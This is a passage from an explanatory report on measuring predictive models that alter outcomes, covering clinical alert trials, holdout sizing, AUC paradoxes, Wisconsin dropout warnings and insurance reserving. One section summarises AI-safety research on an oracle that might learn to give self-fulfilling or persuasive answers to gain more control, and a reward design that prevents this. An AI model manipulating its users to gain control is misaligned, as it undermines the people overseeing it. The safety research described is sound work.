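The constant, 3.841, is the value the chi-squared statistic must reach for significance at the 5% level. For event rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 3.841 × 0.4375 / 0.005, or about 336 cases per group.

Gower-Winter and Krempl describe this as the minimum for reliable detection, but it is too small for that. They derive it by assuming that each group has exactly its average number of events, then finding the N at which the statistic just reaches 3.841. Real results vary around the average, so about half of all experiments of this size would miss the effect. The usual calculation for an 80% chance of detection is

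N = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²,

which gives about 683, roughly twice as many.

| Event rates | Cases per group, 2026 formula (about 50% chance of detection) | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 29 | 55 |
| 10% and 20% | 98 | 196 |
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 683 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 3,793 | 7,747 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,219 | 14,748 |

The ward's alerts have such a large effect that an experiment on 110 patients would probably detect it. Effects on rare events are much harder to detect. A rise from 1% to 1.5% is proportionally the same as one from 10% to 15%, but detecting it takes 11 times as many cases. An organisation limited to 1,000 cases per group has little chance of detecting either of the last two effects in the table. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where a given budget is too small to detect the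 effect. They suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a model in these settings if experiments are also costly or unethical and no other method can detect the effect.

The researchers knew of no dataset collected to study this question, so they used the Open Bandits dataset from an online fashion shop, which had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the left and right positions as the two "predictions" and clicks as the outcomes. In the full data, position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test found it in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. Discarding most of the recommendations that nobody clicked raised the detection rate in samples of 1,000 from 5% to 23%, but the shop would still have had to show customers the discarded recommendations.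 The case study shows how hard it is to detect a slight effect, but it doesn't show that any prediction had one, because a position on a page is not a prediction.

The test can miss large effects if they cancel out. If a "yes" prediction lowers the event rate from 50% to 25% for half the cases and raises it from 0% to 25% for the other half, the average stays at 25%. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that a negative result therefore can't rule out an effect unless predictions affect everyone in a similar way.

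Random predictions are also unsuitable for many real decisions. A hospital that used them would give staff false alarms and false reassurance about real patients. Staff who discovered this would stop responding to the predictions, which would change the effect under study. The test also can't measure a model's accuracy, because the predictions are random. Once an organisation has a model worth using, hiding genuine predictions is safer and more informative.

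### Randomising whole sites

Staff who see some alerts may learn which kinds of patient the model flags, then treat similar patients whose alerts are hidden. This would make the two groups more alike and the alerts seem less effective than they are. It could have happened in the electrocardiogram trial. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the trial randomised individual patients of 39 physicians, who could have had patients in both groups. Doctors could also see each patient's age, heart rate and early-warning score, which correlated with the software's risk score.

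In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) are not very worried about such learning. They argue that if staff permanently improve, the improvement is part of current practice, and a new model should take it into account. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital that wants to update its model, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to know what would have happened if the hospital had never had one, because the staff have already learned from the model.

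Randomising whole teams or wards keeps care given with predictions separate from care given without them. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports a trial that randomised 120 primary care teams, so that 181 clinicians had access to a model's results and 177 did not. This design also accounts for spillovers within a site, such as a high score for one patient drawing a nurse's attention away from another. Wards that share an intensive-care unit can still compete for its beds, in which case the hospital would have to randomise larger groups.

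The disadvantage is that patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the required sample size rises from 683 to about 1,360 patients per group.

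*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a much larger trial, with 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals and a target of 65,250 patients. The software raised an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: low blood pressure, fast breathing and reduced consciousness. At first, it recorded the alerts on every ward but hid them from staff. Every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more wards, in random order, until staff on all 45 could see them. The researchers could therefore compare patients with visible and hidden alerts during the same period, and compare each ward before and after its alerts became visible.

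Introducing the system gradually makes it easier to give it to every ward eventually. But later months have more wards with visible alerts, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the alerts. The trial began in October 2019, and its *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* records that some wards were later used for COVID-19 patients. Once alerts were visible in the last five wards, the trial also had no holdout group for measuring accuracy in later years.

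### How many patients to leave unscored

When hospitals update a model, they also need outcomes from patients it did not score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose leaving a random group of patients unscored before each update and fitting the new model only to that group, so that it does not learn from outcomes the old score has altered. The group should be large enough to produce a good model, but its members miss the benefit of the current one.

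Let N be the total number of patients and n the number left unscored. If k₁ is the average harm to an unscored patient and k₂(n) the average harm to a patient scored by a model fitted to n cases, the total harm is

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

Suppose there are 100,000 patients, and 10% of those who are not scored have a harmful event. Among patients scored by a new model, the rate is 0.08 + 5/n, where n is the number of cases used to fit the model. A model fitted to 250 cases would then give a rate of 10%, the same as using no model.

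| Patients left unscored | Events among them | Events among scored patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 8,415 | 8,515 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 7,995 | 8,245 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 7,695 | 8,195 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7,245 | 8,245 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 6,420 | 8,420 |

The best holdout size is 5,000. The new model would have prevented about 95 of the 500 events in that group if its members had been scored. The total changes little for sizes between 2,500 and 10,000. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring towards a larger holdout, because a poor model harms everyone who receives its scores. When a model improves with data in this way, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a holdout only twice as large.

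They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, they estimated the best size for the group without scores as 10,271 of the 400,000 women using one method and 13,313 using another. The expected numbers of pre-eclampsia cases were almost identical, at 8,172 and 8,164. The researchers did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how the score would improve with a larger sample.

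The harm to the unscored women is harder to determine. The paper puts the rate of pre-eclampsia without the score at 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another, and its totals imply a rate of about 2.04% with a new model. At these rates, leaving 10,271 women unscored would cause between 17 and 32 extra cases. But the rates with and without the score come from different studies, in which about 2.5% and 2.7% of women had pre-eclampsia, so part of the difference may not be due to the score.

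Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, in a large enough population, regular holdouts lead to less total harm than never updating the model, refitting it to patients it has already affected, or any alternative that leaves some error however much data the hospital collects. The proof relies heavily on this remaining error. They argue that alternatives nearly always leave some, because hospitals rarely record how far a score influenced a decision. A hospital with unusually good records might do as well by estimating the missing outcomes.

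Drift can also make a model less accurate between holdouts. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend collecting the unscored cases as late as possible before each update, so that the new model starts with recent data. In their simulation, harm rose over time when nobody updated the model and rose much faster when developers refitted it to altered outcomes. With holdouts, harm stayed low apart from a brief rise each time patients went unscored. More frequent updates allow less drift but leave more patients unscored over the years. A small permanent holdout would give earlier warning of a sudden change, but it might take a long time to collect enough cases for a new model.

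### An oracle scored only on unread answers

Researchers in AI safety have used hidden predictions to remove a system's incentive to influence outcomes. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a future AI system that only answers questions but is far more capable than its users. If its training rewards accuracy, the system may learn to give self-fulfilling answers, or answers that persuade people to give it more control.

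Their counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise the system receives zero and shuts down before people read what it wrote. If o is the answer and F the quantity in question, the reward is

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which gives the best expected score to the average value of F. The best answer is therefore the value to expect if nobody reads it. Influencing readers cannot improve the score, because the system earns nothing when it has readers.

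Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earned its basic profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the forecast if people did. A company with a basic profit of 6 and a published forecast of 6 would earn 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for unread forecasts but not for published ones. The design is meant to work this way, but this limits how the forecasts can be used. An investor who wanted to know what the company would earn after publication would need a forecast of 10.5, the only one that comes true when published. The counterfactual oracle is better suited to warnings, where people want to know what will happen if they do nothing.

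The design also limits people to questions whose answers the automatic process can check without being open to manipulation. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test it when the answer is erased. They must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

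*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the safety argument with a diagram of what affects the system's reward. The diagram has no path to the reward from the world in which people read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the world model that the system uses for planning. Users can then read every answer, but overseers lose the clean evidence that a holdout provides, because the design no longer produces real outcomes from unread answers.

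### When withholding is defensible

In the ward example, hiding 100 alerts allowed 25 more patients to go into shock. Hiding only 20 would have reduced that number to five, but the margin of error for the positive predictive value would have grown from 10 percentage points to about 22. Ansari and colleagues call random withholding a perpetual or recurring randomised trial. They accept that it measures performance accurately, but worry about patients whose predictions are withheld once clinicians rely on a model and its use has become standard care.

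In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) examine the case for accepting such harm. Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by saying that they don't know which treatment is better. They can't say this about a score that is known to help, and a hospital has no reason to use one that doesn't. Chislett and colleagues argue instead that if a hospital cannot update its score safely, the score will get worse for everyone. Patients without a score can still receive the same treatments, and their doctors can still assess their risk. When an illness is more severe, these patients stand to lose more, but an outdated score would also do more harm to everyone else, so severity alone does not determine whether withholding scores is justified.

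Chislett and colleagues compare two real models. SPARRA gives Scottish family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year. They think a holdout could be acceptable here because doctors have time to notice problems in other ways. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimates for hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a missed warning could be fatal. They consider withholding its alerts a gross violation of research ethics even if patients consented, and patients this ill are in no position to consent.

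In less urgent settings, asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a model fitted to them may work badly for groups that seldom volunteer. Randomising whole areas means neighbours receive the same care, but it could make care depend unfairly on where people live. Chislett and colleagues also warn that withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health service.

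Their verdict on sepsis alerts depends on the alerts being helpful. An ethics board approved the Saudi trial, which hid sepsis alerts on whole wards. Arabi and colleagues cited two earlier trials in intensive care that had found no benefit from electronic sepsis screening, and a study that had linked an alert to greater antibiotic use and more infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. Because the benefit was uncertain, patients with hidden alerts were not clearly worse off. This defence would be much weaker for a hospital that had already shown that its alerts save lives.

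## Judging the effect on people instead of the accuracy

A hospital that has shown its alerts save lives may not need to know how accurate they are. Predictions help or harm patients only through what people do about them. An overseer can therefore evaluate the model together with the rule for acting on it, by whether people do better under this policy than they would have under the old one.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its discrimination stays the same or improves, and works out when this happens. It is most likely when doctors use a prediction to decide who should go without a treatment. Doctors already do this in small cell lung cancer, where the Manchester score is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that would probably be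 futile.

### How withdrawing a treatment can raise the AUC

Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with the better outlook, assuming the side effects are worth bearing only for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it.

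Suppose the centre has 100 patients with each type of tumour. If it gives everyone radiotherapy, 50 patients with fast-growing tumours and 70 with slow-growing tumours survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, 30 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing: survived, died | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
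| Slow-growing: survived, died | 70, 30 | 70, 30 |
| Average survival | 60% | 50% |
| Survivors who had the higher score (sensitivity) | 58% | 70% |
| Deaths among those with the lower score (specificity) | 63% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

When there are only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, and the AUC rises by 0.10 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

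A calibration check would show a problem, since the model forecast 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But the usual remedy is to update the model, and, as in the ECMO example, the updated forecast of 30% would make withholding the treatment look even more reasonable. The updated model would also be performatively stable.

### Reading a change in the AUC

The proof covers a simple case in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before using the model, staff treated either everyone or nobody. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack.

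In the paper's terms, a model is harmful if some group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one, and self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. The definition of self-fulfilling includes models that change nothing and some that help.

Under the new policy, staff treat only the higher-scoring group. The lower-scoring group loses the treatment if staff used to treat everyone, and the higher-scoring group gains it if they used to treat nobody. In both cases, a treatment that makes the predicted outcome more likely widens the gap between the groups, which raises the AUC. A treatment that makes the outcome less likely has the opposite effect.

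An overseer who knows the old policy, and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, can then work out what a change in the AUC means:

| Predicted outcome | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (treat patients with the best outlook) | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good (treat patients with the best outlook) | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad (treat patients at highest risk) | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
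| Bad (treat patients at highest risk) | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy policy belongs in the first row. The ward with septic-shock alerts belongs in the last row if nobody received the treatment before the hospital introduced the model. The model's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because the treatment worked, and a hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUC would no longer prevent the 50 cases.

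The table does not include the model's accuracy on old records. A model with an excellent AUC in validation can do as much harm as one with a mediocre AUC. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They therefore criticise American and European medicines regulators, whose guidance on monitoring AI after approval focuses on predictive performance.

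The table is much less useful if staff already treated some patients and not others before adopting the model, as they do in most hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each gave radiotherapy to half the patients with fast-growing tumours and half of those with slow-growing ones, then adopted the model's policy. At hospital A, the treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points for patients with fast-growing tumours and 10 points for those with slow-growing ones. At hospital B, these figures are reversed.

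| | A: before | A: after | B: before | B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, fast-growing | 40% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Survival, slow-growing | 65% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Average survival | 52.5% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The AUC rises by the same amount at both hospitals, but average survival falls at A and rises at B. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies of this kind, and features with more than two values, to future work. They recommend the table only for checking a model that somebody has already deployed without a proper evaluation.

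Even then, the change in AUC may add little, because an overseer needs records from before and after deployment to calculate it and could use those records to compare survival directly. Anything else that changed in the meantime can affect either comparison, but survival is what patients care about.

### When calibration does not change

The paper also proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has not changed the outcome it predicts, because each group still has the event as often as it used to. Either staff still treat the group the same way, or the change in treatment had no effect on the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. An overseer who insists on unchanged calibration would therefore reject the ward's successful alerts.

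The proof relies on each group having its own score. Suppose two kinds of patient share a forecast of 50%, and the hospital starts to treat both. If the treatment lowers the risk to 40% for one kind and raises it to 60% for the other, the average is still 50%, so the model remains calibrated even though using it has changed every patient's risk.

A model can also be useful without affecting the outcome it predicts. If radiotherapy did nothing for fast-growing tumours, withdrawing it would leave survival at 50% and the model perfectly calibrated. Patients would avoid the side effects, which was the purpose of the policy. Calling such a model "not useful" is therefore too strong unless the predicted outcome is the only one that matters.

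### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In Wisconsin, researchers could establish a model's accuracy much more firmly than its effect. The state's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 pieces of information to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. The department hoped that schools would give high-risk pupils extra help, such as tutoring or counselling, so a successful warning would be a self-defeating prediction.

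In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. The predictions had an AUC of 0.80.

The scores ranked pupils well but consistently understated their chances of graduating. Effective warnings would have this effect, but probably not to this extent. About 80% of White pupils with scores around 0.35 graduated. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had scores around 0.6, so a school that worked through the list from the lowest score would have reached the White pupils first.

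To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used regression discontinuity, the method described earlier, to look for a jump in graduation rates at a threshold. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled the pupil high risk if the result was below 0.785, so the cut-off was a score of about 0.755. The researchers fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, using pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off, and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. They did the same for the boundary between low and moderate risk.

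| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

A rise of about 5 points would be valuable, since it is roughly the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the results are also compatible with no effect. Although the study covered 215,000 pupils, fewer than 2,000 were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to contribute to the estimate. The study would have needed about four times as many such pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.8 points.

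The comparison also measures only the effect of the label. If counsellors looked at the scores and ignored the labels, graduation rates would not jump at the cut-off even if the system was helping. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a second test, based on work by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, to check whether adding the system's scores to everything else known about pupils improved forecasts of graduation, as it might if the scores had influenced who graduated. This test also could not rule out that the predictions had no effect.

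The researchers then tested whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on data about schools and districts alone, and a second on data about each pupil as well. They compared the 11% of pupils whom each model rated least likely to graduate, since the state's system labelled about that share as high risk. In the first model's group, 68% of pupils graduated, compared with 61% in the second's, so the second model was better at finding future dropouts.

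Perdomo and colleagues argue that the extra accuracy would not have produced more graduates. Suppose extra help adds 5 percentage points to any pupil's chance of graduating if that chance is below 95%. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each year, so helping 11% of them would add about 360 graduates, whichever model was used to choose them.

This argument depends on the help working equally well for everyone, which would make pupils labelled moderate risk just as good a target as those labelled high risk. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between groups of pupils, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out large differences. They also acknowledge that the school-level model misses pupils who are struggling in good schools.

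There is a stronger argument for looking at schools. A tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts come from five of its more than 500 high schools, and some remedies, such as smaller classes, can only be applied to a whole school. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that using data on schools or districts was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

### Trials of prediction tools in use

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy. This design, described earlier, randomises whole teams or wards, and here it measures the benefit to patients instead of the accuracy of the predictions.

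*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a large trial of this kind. The CONCERN software looks for signs of worry in nurses' records, since nurses check a patient more often and write more when something seems wrong. Every hour it gives each patient a green, yellow or red icon that the whole care team can see. The researchers randomly chose 37 of 74 units in four American hospitals to display the icons, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays.

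They counted 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the icons and 265 in 27,869 stays without them. NEJM Journal Watch gives these rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 36% lower with the icons. Hospital stays were also about a tenth shorter, but unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common.

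These results would be hard to infer from accuracy measures. The developers had trained the model to predict several events together, including death and transfer to intensive care. The prediction therefore came true when a red icon prompted an early transfer, but looked like a false alarm when the icon led staff to prevent a death without a transfer.

The increase in transfers also complicates the estimate of lives saved. The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first adverse event, so a patient who was transferred unexpectedly and later died in intensive care counted as a transfer. If the icons led to transfers of some patients who then died anyway, those deaths would not have been counted. Comparing all deaths, regardless of earlier adverse events, would show how much of the 36% reduction remains.

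A smaller trial measured dispatchers' decisions instead of patients' outcomes. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions when two Swedish dispatch centres had more low-priority patients waiting than ambulances. Software estimated each patient's risk and, in a randomly chosen half of these cases, showed the dispatcher which patient had the highest score. The researchers checked whether the first ambulance went to the sickest patient, judged by the vital signs that crews recorded on arrival.

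Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the software's advice and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been right 55.7% of the time. The evidence for an improvement is weak (p = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases, and they warn that the result could lose statistical significance if different random numbers were used to fill in missing vital signs.

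They chose vital signs partly because the developers had not trained the model to predict them, which made the comparison with human judgement fairer. The decision can still affect this measure, because a patient who waits longer for an ambulance has more time to get worse. The trial also does not show whether better choices led to better health.

### Finding out why nothing improved

An overseer who measures only outcomes can learn that a policy has failed without learning why. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, software at an American hospital either sent alerts to a rapid response team or hid them. Of the 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose alerts reached the team went to intensive care, against 18.2% of the others. The researchers had already validated the algorithm, so its accuracy was not enough to change this outcome. (Nor is it obvious which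 direction would have been an improvement, given that more transfers accompanied fewer counted deaths in the CONCERN trial.)

In the ward with 1,000 patients, different faults can produce similar outcomes. Without the model, 140 patients go into shock. Every row of the table except the last assumes that the treatment halves a patient's risk.

| | Alerts that lead to treatment | Shock after a hidden alert | Shock after a visible alert | Total cases if all alerts are visible |
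|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 100% | 50% | 25% | 90 |
| The model picks patients at random | 100% | 14% | 7% | 126 |
| Staff ignore the alerts | 0% | 50% | 50% | 140 |
| The treatment does nothing | 100% | 50% | 50% | 140 |

On a ward of this size, the difference between 126 and 140 cases could easily be due to chance, so the total does not show which of the three faults is present. Each fault calls for a different response: replacing the model, changing how staff use it, or finding a better treatment. Records of who received treatment would show whether staff were ignoring the alerts. Hiding some alerts at random would help tell a poor model from a useless treatment.

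According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Wisconsin did not prescribe what schools should do about a high-risk score and did not systematically record what they did. About two-thirds of districts looked at the scores each year, but doing so does not in itself help pupils. If the labels had no effect, nobody can tell whether schools did nothing or did things that didn't work. Earlier trials of similar systems also make it hard to separate an ineffective system from poor implementation. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured. The schools had struggled to put the system into practice, so the trial is weak evidence of what a well-run system could achieve.

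The Swedish trial recorded both the software's advice and the dispatchers' decisions, so the two can be compared. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the patient with the highest score 80.9% of the time when they saw the advice, and 54.0% of the time when they did not. Spangler and colleagues estimate that dispatchers who saw the advice would have been right 72.2% of the time, instead of 68.3%, if they had always followed it. This implies that when these dispatchers overrode the software, its choice would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

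The software also displayed a confidence level with its advice. The advice was right 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both cases. Dispatchers could therefore improve their decisions somewhat by using the advice better, but the model's choice of patient would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Balcarcel and colleagues likewise want hospitals to measure how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations, which would help explain any apparent loss of accuracy.

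Researchers can also check the predictions before anyone acts on them. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the plan for a trial in American primary care, describes a model that predicts opioid overdoses. The researchers ran the model silently for four months before the trial to check its calibration. If the trial finds no benefit, they will have some evidence about whether inaccurate predictions were the reason.

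That evidence becomes less useful as patients and care change. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a trial can take years, by which time the model may need updating and testing again. The Swedish trial lasted nearly four years, and its researchers retrained the model twice. Although the trial was designed to judge decisions, they still needed a measure of accuracy to keep the model up to date. They first retrained it because a monitoring committee, which was tracking how well the risk scores matched patients' vital signs, thought the model might be getting worse.

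## Whether ordinary records can tell real improvement from distortion

A committee that suspects that a model is getting worse usually has to judge from the records its organisation already keeps. Those records can fit two explanations that require opposite responses.

On the ward, 50 of the 200 patients with an alert go into septic shock. Two explanations fit these records. The one given so far is that 100 would have gone into shock without treatment, and the treatment prevented shock in half of them. The other is that the model has decayed since the hospital validated it, so that only 50 would have gone into shock without treatment, and the treatment does nothing. The hospital should keep the model and the treatment in the first case and replace both in the second.

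The number of shock cases among the 800 patients with no alert can reveal that the model has decayed, provided that the number of patients who would go into shock without treatment is still 140. The working model missed 40 of those 140. The decayed model finds only 50, so it leaves 90 cases among the 800. But if the hospital now admits healthier patients, and only 90 would go into shock without treatment, the decayed model leaves 40 cases there, as the working model did. Every cell of the table is then the same whether the model still works or has decayed.

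Hiding some alerts at random can distinguish a good model from one that has decayed. With 40 hidden alerts, the overseer would expect about 20 cases if the model is good and 10 if it has decayed. A rule that calls the model good at 15 cases or more would be wrong about one time in 20, whether the model is good or has decayed. A reliable estimate of the treatment's effect from another source would also work, if the causal assumptions described earlier hold.

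An insurance supervisor has a similar problem with the ratio of payments to case reserves. Suppose each year's claims eventually cost an insurer $100 million, and after 12 months it has usually paid $40 million and reserved the other $60 million, a ratio of 0.67. One year the ratio rises to 1.0.

| $ million at 12 months | Usual year | Faster settlement | Weaker reserves | Costlier claims, weaker reserves |
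|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Case reserves | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Ratio | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of claims closed | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Final cost | 100 | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| Shortfall in reserves | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 |

A supervisor can use the amount paid to tell faster settlement (50 paid, 50 reserved) from weaker reserves (40 paid, 40 reserved), provided that the number of claims and their cost have not changed. In the last column, claims cost more. Payments and reserves are the same as under faster settlement, but the insurer is $25 million short. To tell these two cases apart, the supervisor also needs the share of claims closed, which has risen only under faster settlement.

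### How faster closing looks like fuller reserves

Counting closed claims helps, but faster closing also changes which claims remain open. Fleming and Mayer (1988), in *Adjusting Incurred Losses for Simultaneous Shifts in Payment Patterns*, simulated an insurer whose reserving practice never changed. It had 400 claims from each year between 1980 and 1985. In the year a claim was reported, the insurer reserved 75% of its final cost, and it kept that figure until the claim closed. Claims that took longer to close cost more on average. Fleming and Mayer then moved every closure due in 1986 to 1985.

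The average reserve on an open claim jumped in 1985, although adjusters had not started to reserve more fully. Closing small claims faster can raise this average by itself. Suppose an insurer has ten open claims at a given age, five with reserves of $10,000 and five with reserves of $50,000. The average is $30,000. If the insurer closes three more of the small claims than it used to by that age, the average of the remaining seven is about $38,600, or 29% higher. Berquist and Sherman's adjustment starts by comparing average open reserves across years, so an actuary using it could restate years of old reserves to match a change that never happened. A slowdown in closing small claims has the opposite effect and makes reserves look weaker.

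Faster closing also affects incurred losses. If a claim that will cost $100,000 counts as $75,000 while it is open, closing it a year early adds the other $25,000 to incurred losses a year sooner. In the earlier example of the payment software, incurred losses stayed at 800 when payments sped up, which happens only if the reserves on the claims that close are right on average.

The ordinary projections for the simulated insurer were $134.2 million from incurred losses and $188.7 million from paid losses. Fleming and Mayer restated the payments at the latest closing rate, as Berquist and Sherman do, and then moved part of the case reserves to match. For example, if restating leaves three claims open at a given age, and the reserves come from a later date when eight were open, they move three-eighths of those reserves. The restated projections were about $126 million from incurred losses and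 $125 million from paid losses, and the incurred projection was closer to the simulated outcome than before. The jump in the average reserve also shrank.

However, it did not disappear, and the researchers knew it was false only because they had written the simulation. They also assumed that people report claims as quickly as before, which may not be true for an insurer that has just introduced a reporting app. They tell actuaries to meet the staff who set the reserves, whatever the restated figures suggest.

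### A statistical test for a change in reserving

Duvall (1992), in *Testing for Shifts in Reserve Adequacy*, wanted an objective check on judgements of this kind. The test uses the 36 incurred-loss figures in Berquist and Sherman's malpractice example and fits a regression of the form

ln(incurred losses) = constant + effect of claim numbers + yearly trend + effect of age + shift,

where the shift applies only to figures from the last two calendar years. If reserving practice has not changed, the estimated shift should be close to zero.

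Recent figures were an estimated 27.4% higher than earlier practice would have produced. Including this shift in the regression lowered the estimated yearly growth in claim costs from 25.8% to 18.5%, because the regression no longer treated the recent jump as growth. A rival version let the shift vary with the age of the claims. It estimated no increase at 12 months, 23% at 24, 38% at 36 and 51% at 48, with yearly growth of 23%. Duvall preferred this version, which fitted slightly better.

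The two versions give quite different accounts of what the adjusters did, but their yearly projections add up to similar final costs of about $630 million and $640 million, compared with $838 million from the original records. An actuary who needs only the total might not mind which version is right. However, Berquist and Sherman's own restated figures imply about $520 million, so replacing a chosen trend with an estimated one raised the total by more than $100 million.

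The shift variable also cannot identify the cause of a shift. It would reflect a court ruling that made malpractice claims more expensive in those two years, or the early closing of claims that adjusters had reserved too low. It would not capture a steady change across every calendar year, because the yearly trend would absorb that change. The same thing happens in the payment tables that *What Paid Triangles Identify about Reserve Uncertainty* examines.

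The statistical evidence for the shift is probably weaker than it looks. The estimate is 2.8 times its standard error, but that standard error assumes the 36 errors are independent. Each row of the table is a running total for one accident year, so an unusually expensive year will tend to be high at every age. Duvall checked for dependence by comparing neighbouring figures in a list sorted by age. Most neighbours in that list come from different accident years, so the check could easily miss dependence within an accident year.

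The same regression, run on paid losses, tests for a change in settlement speed. Running it on both tables would be sensible, because if incurred losses shift but payments do not, that is at least some evidence that reserving has changed.

### When software speeds some claims and slows others

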